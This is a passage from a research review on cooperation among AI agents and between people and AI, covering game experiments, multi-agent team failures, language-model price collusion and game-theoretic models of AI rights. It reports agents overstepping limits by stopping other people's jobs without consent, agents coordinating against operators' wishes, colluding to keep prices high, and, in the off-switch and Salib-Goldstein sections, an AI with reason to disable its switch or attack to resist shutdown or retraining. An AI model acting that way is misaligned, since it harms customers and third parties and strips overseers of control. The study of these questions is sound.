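The instructions explain part of these results. A model told to maximise its own points is following its instructions when it defects in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues gave this instruction deliberately, to test whether the mechanisms work for selfish players, so their experiments measure how well models pursue a selfish goal and reveal little about how models behave without one. Experiments that state no goal have the opposite problem, because the model must infer which goal the researcher intended.

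Models may also recognise famous games. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers suspect this is either because the game is simple or because it appears so often in training data. A description alone can prompt cooperative behaviour. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude limited its use of a shared stock for the sake of the group, even though this made it insolvent. The simulation contained no dilemma, because no agent's use affected any other agent.

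The stakes in these games are small and imaginary, since an agent can't spend its points and no user loses money when the agent plays badly. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models cooperated more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas as the stated stakes rose. Behaviour in low-stakes games may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour when the stakes are high.

A group of agents can also resemble people on average without its members behaving like individual people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open-weight models with people in a prisoner's dilemma on a large network. In a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, the best-matching model, a version of Llama 4, cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for people. But cooperation rates varied more between people (a standard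 deviation of 17 percentage points) than between the model's agents (7 points). The similarity in averages is also partly due to choosing the closest match from nine models that behaved very differently from each other.

Games can still help predict how well agents work together. Kumar and colleagues put their 41 models into teams that analysed scientific data on a shared budget. More effort in the coordination game correlated with writing more accurate reports, even after the researchers controlled for the models' general ability.

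### One agent for each person

Two studies from late 2026 tested agents on tasks closer to office work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. It tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 77 scenarios in four settings. In each scenario, people made competing requests for something scarce, such as a computing budget or places in a clinic's calendar.

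Teams of agents did worse than a single agent in every setting tested. When 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget, a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. When groups of people placed a joint order or booking, a single agent was about twice as likely as a team to honour a particular person's request.

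Greed explains only part of this. As teams sharing the budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Selfish agents would be expected to rush to use the budget first. GPT and Qwen agents did act against their peers, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, though the person whose job was stopped may have lost out.

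Many failures in the joint orders came from bad timing. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the relevant request, but it had the message in view only 47–67% of the time when it placed the order. The researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the Opus 5 cases succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without it. In the clinic, telling agents not to put off urgent patients and to act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 team's success from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

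The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conflicting interests, because the single agent also had everyone's requests in one place and didn't have to wait for anyone. The fixes suggest that better procedures can recover much of the loss without changing what the agents want. But the fixes differed between settings, and when people's agents meet by chance, there may be no one to impose them.

### Teams that fail without a conflict of interest

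Agents can also fail together when they all have the same goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The targets were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

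No program could meet both the safety target and the cost target. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the safety target required treating at least 27 of them. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment tested whether a team would strike the same balance between safety and cost as a single agent.

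Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent using the same model. The share fell by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but by only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The gap between teams and single agents wasn't always larger for more capable models. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

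The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer on a team worked on one part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Among runs that matched on testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

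This evidence has limits. The language model that labelled the agents' behaviour was first shown how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the recommender results less clearly. And users often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, since an agent that changes other people's work without permission can cause harm too.

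Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to give one programmer responsibility for the whole system's safety and the authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. With this remedy, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task. The researchers tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

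## When does cooperation between AI agents harm people outside it?

When two shops let AI agents set their prices, the agents can cooperate by keeping prices high, which benefits both shops and harms their customers. A change can be a Pareto improvement for the players in a game and still harm people outside it, so "mutually beneficial" only means beneficial to the players in that game.

### Who gains from a higher price

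Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them 2 per unit, and buyers want 10 − *p* units in total at price *p*. If the sellers compete, each undercuts the other until the price falls to 2, and buyers take 8 units. The first unit is worth about 10 to its buyer and the last about 2, so buyers gain an average of 4 per unit, or 32 in total. If the sellers jointly charge 6, which maximises their combined profit, buyers take only 4 units and gain an average of 2 per unit, or 8 in total.

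| | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | 2 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Sellers jointly charge 6 | 6 | 16 | 8 | 24 |

Buyers lose 24 and sellers gain 16. The other 8 goes to no one, because some people who would have paid more than the cost of 2 now go without. Both groups would be better off if the buyers together paid the sellers 20 to charge 2. The sellers would then have 20 instead of 16, and the buyers 12 instead of 8. But thousands of shoppers can't easily make such a deal.

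The sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. If both charge 6, each earns 8, but a seller who charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost 16. If they meet repeatedly, the threat of a permanent price war can keep both at 6, at the buyers' expense, as long as the probability δ of another round is at least 1/2. With *n* sellers, the minimum δ is 1 − 1/*n*, or 3/4 for four sellers.

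Cooperation between sellers can also help buyers. Suppose each seller makes one of two parts that buyers need together, and each part costs 1 to make. If the sellers set their prices separately, each charges 3.67, because neither considers the sales the other loses when it raises its price. The pair then costs buyers 7.33, the sellers make a total profit of 14.2, and buyers' surplus is 3.6. If the sellers cooperate, they cut the price of the pair to 6, which raises their profit to 16 and buyers' surplus to 8. The same joint price of 6 harms buyers when the sellers would otherwise compete with each other.

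### Algorithms that learned to punish price cuts

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. Fisher (2025) explains that "algorithmic collusion" covers several practices, including the use of software that learns to avoid competition without anyone telling it to.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated two sellers with slightly different products, so a lower price attracted many, but not all, of the rival's customers. Each unit cost the seller 1. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more by changing its price alone, was about 1.47, and a monopoly owning both sellers would have charged about 1.92. Each seller used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each price will earn in the long run. Once their behaviour settled, the sellers made 70–90% of the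 extra profit that a monopoly would have made over competitive pricing.

The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, typically from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time. Algorithms with no memory of past prices could not punish a cut, and they made little extra profit. Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it, with the share of the extra profit falling from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

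### Language models as sellers

Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices and leave notes for themselves, but they couldn't communicate with each other. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Prices ended above the competitive level. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2026 with GPT-5.2, prices averaged 1.79.

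Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected the prices that GPT-4 agents set. They charged 1.69 on average when the instructions mentioned that lower prices sell more, and substantially more when the instructions just repeated the profit goal. Agents given the second wording tended to charge about 0.10 less for every 1.00 their rival had cut its price in the previous round, which fits a mild pattern of reward and punishment. Replacing agents' notes with a warning to avoid price wars raised their prices by about 0.04. Trying to avoid price wars therefore seems to explain part of the behaviour.

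Collusion is harder with four sellers, and real sellers may use different companies' models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested both conditions with the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. The competitive price in this larger market was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows averages for the last 50 of 200 rounds.

| Sellers | Price | Share of monopoly's extra profit |
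|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT agents' prices drifted so high that they drove customers away, which left both buyers and sellers worse off than competition would have.

Lee found that agents rarely punished price cuts once prices had settled. After round 30, Claude and Gemini agents lowered their price only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut them. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at 2.05 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. The high prices seem to have lasted mainly because few agents tried a deep cut, so a more aggressive competitor might have driven them down. Calvano's algorithms, by contrast, had learned to make such cuts unprofitable.

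How a seller sets up its agent can matter as much as the choice of model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where two sellers offer identical products and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Buyers kept only 15% of the available surplus when agents saw each other's prices and set a new price every round, but 95% when agents saw only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing plans every 25 or 50 rounds.

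The agents that saw each other's prices often wrote that undercutting would make the rival charge less later, but they didn't always retaliate when undercut. In one run that mixed two kinds of agent, one charged the maximum price for the last 100 rounds, while the other undercut it in a third of them and took 66% of the profit. Bichler and colleagues don't claim that such patterns are equilibria, since a seller might have earned more by behaving differently.

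### Do the results carry over to real markets?

Many economists doubted the early simulations. *Misunderstanding Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2020) reports that one critic called the subject "fundamentally unimportant". *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examined how the Q-learning algorithm works and found "no immediate reason for alarm". One practical objection was that the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, too many for any shop to run. This objection doesn't apply to language models, because they are already trained when a shop starts using them.

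Differences between sellers are a more lasting obstacle to collusion, but they don't reliably protect buyers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports pricing experiments with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with publicly available weights. Two agents told to value long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one of them was told to value only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data on past prices. With three patient sellers the markup was 36%, and with five it was 3%. Pairing a large model with a smaller one still left prices 21% above the competitive level, with the large model leading and the small one following. In Lee's results, a market with all four models was nearly competitive, but Gemini and Claude together colluded more than either did alone.

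Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older software. A study of German petrol stations found that margins rose after they adopted pricing algorithms. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2025) puts the increase at 38%. Lee notes that where two stations competed locally, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This helps distinguish collusion from better forecasting, which could raise a station's margins even if its competitor had not adopted the software.

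*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) cites a US study that linked pricing algorithms to higher rents and lower occupancy, but its own evidence suggests that prices might be lower when algorithms also bid for advertising. Keppo and colleagues say businesses started using language models too recently to produce public data on a useful scale. The experiments show that these agents can keep prices high, but we don't yet know how often they do so in shops.

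### High prices without an agreement

Calvano and colleagues point out that competition law typically targets explicit agreements between rivals. If each seller watches the others and decides alone to keep its price high, there may be no agreement to prosecute, even if buyers pay what a cartel would charge.

A legal case can be easier to bring when competing firms use a go-between. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) describes the allegations against RealPage, a company whose software recommended rents to many large US landlords. Critics say the software used competitors' combined data to help landlords raise rents together. The US Justice Department's case focused on this information sharing. The agents in the pricing experiments had no go-between and had only the information they could observe in the market.

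Sellers may also not know what their software is doing. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. A merchant could accept that answer in good faith and still charge collusive prices. Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, warned companies in 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

A court might struggle to decide which seller to blame for high prices. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and kept prices up, but Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less. Penalising the seller that raises prices would therefore miss the sellers that profit most from the increase.

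Telling AI agents not to collude may not stop them. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a written prohibition did not reduce collusion between language models, while outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion, so the effect of a prohibition may depend on the model or the market. Bichler and colleagues recommend testing the whole pricing system against different rivals and with different information, and recording its instructions, memory and prices.

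### Choosing whom an agent cooperates with

Researchers who want AI agents to cooperate don't want them to do so in every situation. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that firms should compete on price, and that some approaches to AI safety rely on competition between AI systems. Operators may also need agents to work separately. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to work separately had coordinated against their operators' wishes in a July incident.

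An agent can't tell from the players' payoffs alone whether it should cooperate. Two charities deciding whether to fund climate work and two sellers deciding whether to keep prices high can face the same payoff matrix, even though the charities' cooperation benefits outsiders and the sellers' harms them. Training an agent to cooperate in general could therefore make it collude. For example, Tennant and colleagues' rule against defecting on a partner that has just cooperated would forbid undercutting a rival that had just kept its price high.

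Designers could make agents count outsiders' payoffs as well. Suppose the two sellers' agents jointly maximise profit plus *w* times buyers' surplus. In the first example they would charge (12 − 10*w*)/(2 − *w*), which is 6 when *w* is 0 and 2 when *w* is 1. At *w* = 1/2 they would charge 4.67, still more than twice the cost. But a seller choosing between agents has a reason to pick one that gives buyers no weight.

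Restricting what agents can see would not change their aims. An agent could, for instance, exchange delivery data with a supplier without receiving competitors' prices. But hiding prices from rival sellers is difficult because buyers need to see them, and it doesn't always work. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

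The people best placed to impose such limits may not want to. Sellers gain from high prices, and a platform that takes a percentage of sales can gain too. In the first example, raising the price from 2 to 6 increases buyers' total spending from 16 to 24, so a 10% commission rises from 1.6 to 2.4. A company that sells pricing agents is paid by sellers. Buyers have no direct say in how the agents work, so they depend on legislators, regulators and courts. These institutions already decide which agreements between competitors are lawful, including any between AI developers.

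## Do people cooperate with machines as they do with each other?

In many dealings, a person and a machine each choose whether to cooperate, as when a driver decides whether to let a driverless car into a line of traffic. In one-off games, Americans exploited cooperative machines more than they exploited people. In repeated games, where a machine can retaliate, people have cooperated with machines about as much as with each other.

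### A machine that makes promises and keeps them

In 2018, researchers published an algorithm called S# (pronounced "S sharp") after comparing 25 existing algorithms in many types of repeated two-player games. The algorithm that performed best overall, S++, quickly learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but when it played four games with people, the pairs reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds.

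S++ chooses from a menu of strategies. Some of these offer the partner a particular split of the gains and punish any departure from it until the partner has lost more than it gained. S++ sets a target payoff, spends a few rounds following a strategy that might reach it, and then adjusts the target based on the results. S# adds messages to S++, using a fixed list of phrases. Before each round, it can propose a deal, threaten punishment or announce forgiveness. It also takes its partner's proposals into account, but less often if the partner keeps breaking them.

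The researchers tested these algorithms with 220 people in 472 repeated games. In the final study, which used three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. These two kinds of pair did about equally well, but two copies of S# did better because S# rarely abandoned cooperation once it was established and usually kept its promises. Many people broke off cooperation and broke their promises, and those who broke off cooperation almost always earned less as a result.

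But the software hid who was playing, and many participants couldn't tell S# from a person. The result shows that a machine can behave in a way that gets people to cooperate. People may respond differently when they know they are playing with a machine.

### Expecting kindness and exploiting it

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) cite a 2019 experiment in which cooperation collapsed once people knew that their partner was a machine. They tested two explanations: people might expect machines to be selfish, or they might take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate.

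In nine online experiments, people played a game once, knowing whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role. Each point was worth two cents, so the highest payoff in most of the games was $2. In the trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points for each player and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player.

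| | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, but cooperated with it significantly less in the first three games. The difference in the stag hunt was not significant. In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator earns less than they would by cooperating, but still more than their partner. If people had mainly wanted to beat the machine, they should have defected more often in that game too.

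In another game, the partner took a risk that could benefit only the participant, who then chose whether to share the proceeds or keep them all. Of the participants who reached this choice, 43% shared when the partner was human and 22% when it was an AI. Those who kept everything felt much less guilty when the partner was an AI. Only about 50 of these participants faced each type of partner, but the result fits the pattern in the larger experiments.

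This behaviour can destroy the joint gain if the machine learns from it. A first player in the trust game gets 30 points by stopping. Trusting gets 70 if the second player shares and 0 otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of sharing is above about 43%. Human first players who trusted these Americans would average about 53 points, while an AI would average about 24. A machine that maximised its own points would learn to stop, and the human would then get 30 too, instead of 70 from sharing or 100 from not sharing. Karpus and colleagues similarly warn that machines could become less cooperative by learning from how people treat them.

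People cooperate less with machines than with each other, a gap researchers call the "machine penalty". Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, note that drivers are also less willing to give way to driverless cars than to other drivers.

### Who gets the machine's winnings?

A machine has no use for money, so if nobody collects its points, a person who takes 100 points instead of cooperating for 70 each hurts no one. "Exploitation" may then be the wrong word. Karpus and colleagues therefore repeated the trust game and told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, but people still exploited it.

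Players may care more about a particular person than about an institution. In a bachelor's thesis reviewing the research, *Behavioral economics for AI-augmented scenarios*, Tuloisela (2024) concludes that people tend to remain concerned for others when they know that another human will receive the machine's winnings. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* page reports that willingness to cooperate depends strongly on how experimenters handle the machine's payoffs. It adds that researchers disagree about how to handle them, which makes results hard to compare.

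However, people don't always cooperate with a machine as they would with a person, even when it acts for one. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports on five games in which an AI sometimes made the decision in place of a person. In all five, people who faced the AI made choices that led to lower payoffs than the choices of people who faced a human.

The evidence on emotional displays also conflicts. Tuloisela concludes that emotional or cultural expressions can make people cooperate with a machine even when no human receives its winnings. Wang and colleagues say that giving machines emotional expressions or human-like faces has had little effect.

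The players' country may matter as well. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma for similar stakes, and compared them with the earlier American players. As second players in the trust game, 66% of the Japanese participants cooperated with a human and 56% with an AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, just over 40% cooperated, whether their partner was a human or an AI. Neither difference was significant, though the ten-point gap in the trust game may be real and the sample too small to confirm it. That gap was significantly smaller than the American one.

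Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. An AI that trusted the Japanese second players would average about 39 points, so it would gain by trusting them.

### Language models as partners

The AI in the early exploitation experiments couldn't talk or retaliate, but Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested one that could do both. They had 234 people at two British university laboratories play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and told them whether their partner was an AI. Each person played seven games, and after each round there was an 80% chance of another. If both players cooperated, they got 30 points each, and if both defected, they got 17 each. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. People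 earned £14.89 on average, including £5 for taking part.

Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. A single free-form chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it little further, to 85%. People who chatted with a human before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI. That difference was borderline statistically significant and had faded by the last three games.

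The payoffs help explain why one chat had such a large effect. By the same calculation as for grim trigger and always defecting, cooperating is better for anyone who thinks there is at least a 27% chance that the partner will reciprocate. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in nearly every game, even without chat, and then mostly played tit-for-tat. Over an average game of five rounds, always cooperating with such a partner earns 150 points, while always defecting earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Many of the people who defected were therefore losing money because they lacked confidence in their partner. In the American trust game, by contrast, people already expected the AI to cooperate, and they earned more by exploiting it.

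People also seemed to use different strategies with human and AI partners. When they could chat every round, an estimated 40% played tit-for-tat against a human and none did against the AI. An estimated 40% cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15% with a human. But GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so these estimates can't cleanly separate people who would never retaliate from people who had nothing to retaliate against.

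The experiment had no human pairs who played without chat, so it can't show whether chat removed a machine penalty or there was none to remove. The people who chatted with the AI were at one laboratory, and those who played without chat or with another human were at the other. Anwar and Georgalos don't expect the location to have mattered, since the two groups of students were similar.

Talking doesn't always lead players to cooperate when they meet only once. Wang and colleagues recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, believing they had a new partner in each round. The partners exchanged messages before choosing. Some students played other students, and the rest played GPT-4-based agents that the researchers had instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair agents were meant to balance their own interest against the common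 interest, leaning slightly towards their own. Students earned 63 yuan (about $9) on average.

When students knew they were playing machines, only the fair agents received as much cooperation as human partners did. Students cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, even though those agents always kept their promises. The main results were the same when the researchers told students only that their partners might be humans or machines.

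Students still broke promises to the fair agents more often than to other students, but they also reached more agreements with the agents. The fair agents sometimes broke promises themselves, mostly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are willing to cooperate with a partner who might withdraw cooperation if it isn't returned, even when they won't meet again. But the agents differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that an occasional broken promise causes people to cooperate more.

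### Letting an agent play for you

People can also have a machine play on their behalf. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. They used the shared-loss game discussed earlier, which language models also played. Six players must together pay 120 into a pool or face a 90% risk of loss.

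Some participants chose one of five simple agents, and others set the rules of their own agent. They couldn't change the agent during the game.

| | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People playing for themselves | 8 of 12 |
| People choosing a ready-made agent | 13 of 15 |
| People setting their own agent's rules | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

Delegation looks helpful here, but the samples are small. If two more of the all-human groups had succeeded, their success rate would have been 83%, close to the 87% for ready-made agents. Delegation also made payoffs more unequal, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

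In the mixed groups, people didn't know which players were agents. In groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought the humans had contributed more, though the agents had actually contributed slightly more.

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which delegation often made success less likely. The 460 participants played in groups of four with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss. Some played for themselves, while others programmed an agent to respond to what the rest of the group had paid. In the first game, 42 of the 71 delegating groups reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves.

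When players could pay only 0, 2 or 4 per round, groups that delegated to agents contributed significantly more, averaging 92 in the first game, but were no more likely to succeed. Some overshot the target and others missed it. When players could pay any whole number from 0 to 4, delegation did not significantly change contributions, and only about half the delegating groups succeeded, compared with 91% of groups whose members played for themselves. People playing for themselves could adjust their payments as the group neared the target, while an agent could adjust only in ways its owner had planned.

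Delegation helped groups recover from failure. All participants played a second game they hadn't been told about, and those who had delegated could reprogram their agents for it. After a failed first game, people who delegated raised their contributions, while groups that played for themselves tended to fail again.

Owners who can't change their agent mid-game can't give in to temptation or lash out at a free rider. But the other players in these experiments couldn't read the agent's rules in advance, so they couldn't rely on it as they could on a program with public code.

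### What kind of player is the human?

Suppose people, like some of the trained agents, give their partner's payoff a weight of *w*. In the trust game, the second player can give up 30 points to give the first player 70, so they will share if *w* is above 3/7. In the American experiment, 75% of people acted as if their *w* was above that level for a human partner, but only 34% did for an AI. A model with one fixed *w* for each person would not predict this difference.

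In a repeated game, even a person with a *w* of zero has reason to cooperate with a machine that retaliates. S# and GPT-5.2 both punished defection, and people cooperated with them about as much as with human partners. Designers who want people to cooperate with a machine therefore have reason to make it reciprocate rather than cooperate unconditionally. They may also need to protect anyone who does cooperate unconditionally with an AI, because one built to exploit trust could easily take advantage of them.

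Retaliation is a poor remedy for exploitation in one-off encounters. A driverless car can't safely punish a driver who cuts in front of it, and it may never meet that driver again. If drivers feel little guilt about exploiting driverless cars, their cooperation will depend on outside enforcement, such as traffic law.

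## Could trade and legal rights keep peace between humans and AI with different goals?

People who play against machines in experiments risk a few dollars, but they would risk far more in a dispute with an AI system able to resist its owner. Whether such a system would resist depends on its goals, so one response is to design AI that has no goals except its user's.

### An AI that shares your goals but doesn't know them

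An assistance game is a game of pure common interest, in which a person and an AI system share one payoff that measures how well the outcome suits the person. Only the person knows what they want, so the AI has to work it out from what they say and do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell favours this approach because an AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to act cautiously and accept correction.

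The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues devised in 2016, shows why an AI can have a reason to let its user switch it off. Suppose an AI is considering an action that is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If it acts at once, the average payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. It can instead propose the action and let the user decide whether to switch it off, in which case the payoff is 0. A user who always judges correctly allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

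Real users sometimes judge wrongly. If they do so with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*. That is 5 when the user errs 10% of the time. When the user errs 40% of the time, it is 2, which is the same as acting at once. The AI should defer as long as the chance that the user is wrong is lower than the chance that the action is harmful. An AI therefore has less reason to defer as it grows more confident that the action is good. If it is 95% sure, acting is worth 9, while deferring to a user who errs 10% of the time is worth 8.5.

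The AI's reason to defer also depends on sharing the user's payoff. If the AI gets 10 from the action whether or not it suits the user, acting at once is worth 10 to the AI and deferring to a reliable user is worth only 6. The AI then has a reason to disable the switch.

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, object that this arrangement is one-sided because the AI serves human goals while humans don't consider the AI's. They argue that a more capable AI would therefore have no lasting reason to cooperate. An AI with no goals other than serving human ones wouldn't need a reason. The objection matters if training fails to produce such an AI, and they think nobody could verify that training had succeeded.

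Mossakowski and Grass would rather have each side care about the other. In a Berge equilibrium, each player does what is best for the other, so both would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But each side would have to know what the other wants, believe that the other is trying to help, and be able to detect betrayal. Mossakowski and Grass concede that AI development currently meets none of these conditions.

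### Why both sides might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein assume that developers will build AI whose goals conflict with the developers' own. Their model treats humans as one player and AI as the other. The AI has "moderate power", meaning that it might defeat human attempts to control it but would take a risk by fighting.

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%, and the law lets the company delete or retrain the old system at will. If the AI resisted, the authorities would probably side with the company. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to attack first, and to target others as well as the company. The company gets the benefit of shutting down the AI, but everyone shares the risk of an attack.

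Salib and Goldstein call this situation the "state of nature". Each side can leave the other alone or attack it by trying to disempower it permanently. For humans, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AI. Each cell lists the humans' payoff first.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3,000 / 3,000 | 0 / 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000 / 0 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

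If the other side is peaceful, attacking raises a player's payoff from 3,000 to 5,000, because the winner takes the resources that the loser would have used. If the other side attacks, attacking too raises it from 0 to 1,000. Attacking is therefore dominant, and each side ends up with 1,000. These are the payoffs of Axelrod's tournaments multiplied by a thousand, but here the players can't meet again after an attack, so tit-for-tat doesn't help.

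Two obvious legal remedies fail. A law that punishes AI for harming people adds little deterrence, because the AI already expects its owner to shut it down. A treaty in which each side promises not to attack isn't enforceable, because the winner of a war could ignore or abolish the courts.

### Why a right against deletion is fragile

Another option is to give AI systems basic protections, such as a right against deletion. The owner could still make the AI work almost entirely for the owner's goals, which Salib and Goldstein call exploiting it, but would face a penalty for destroying it. They give these payoffs:

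| | AI obeys | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3,000 / 3,000 | 0 / 5,000 |
| **Humans exploit AI** | 3,500 / 1,500 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The only equilibrium now is for humans to exploit the AI and for the AI to obey. The AI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, while humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. This safety depends on exploitation, because if humans left the AI alone, it would do better to attack, getting 5,000 instead of 3,000.

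Small changes in the payoffs destroy this equilibrium. The right works by transferring payoff from humans to AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, so the total must exceed 4,000. One-sided domination provides 5,000 in the original matrix. If it provided only 3,999, the state of nature would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer could satisfy both sides, because giving the AI 1,000 would leave humans with 2,999.

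The AI may also doubt that humans will respect the right, because they give something up whenever they treat it better. This doubt grows if the AI is becoming more powerful. Humans who expect to be weaker later have a reason to attack while they can still win, and an AI that expects this has a reason to attack first.

### Turning one gamble into many trades

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Companies already have these rights. An AI could then agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. Property rights would stop the AI's owner from confiscating the computing power, and the right to sue would stop people from extorting better terms by threatening to damage the AI.

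A court can enforce a contract for one vaccine because the court still exists if someone breaks it. Both sides can also gain if each receives something it values more than what it gives up. In the model, a completed trade is worth 3 to each side, and a successful attack is worth 5,000. But an attack happens once and trade can continue, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would bring.

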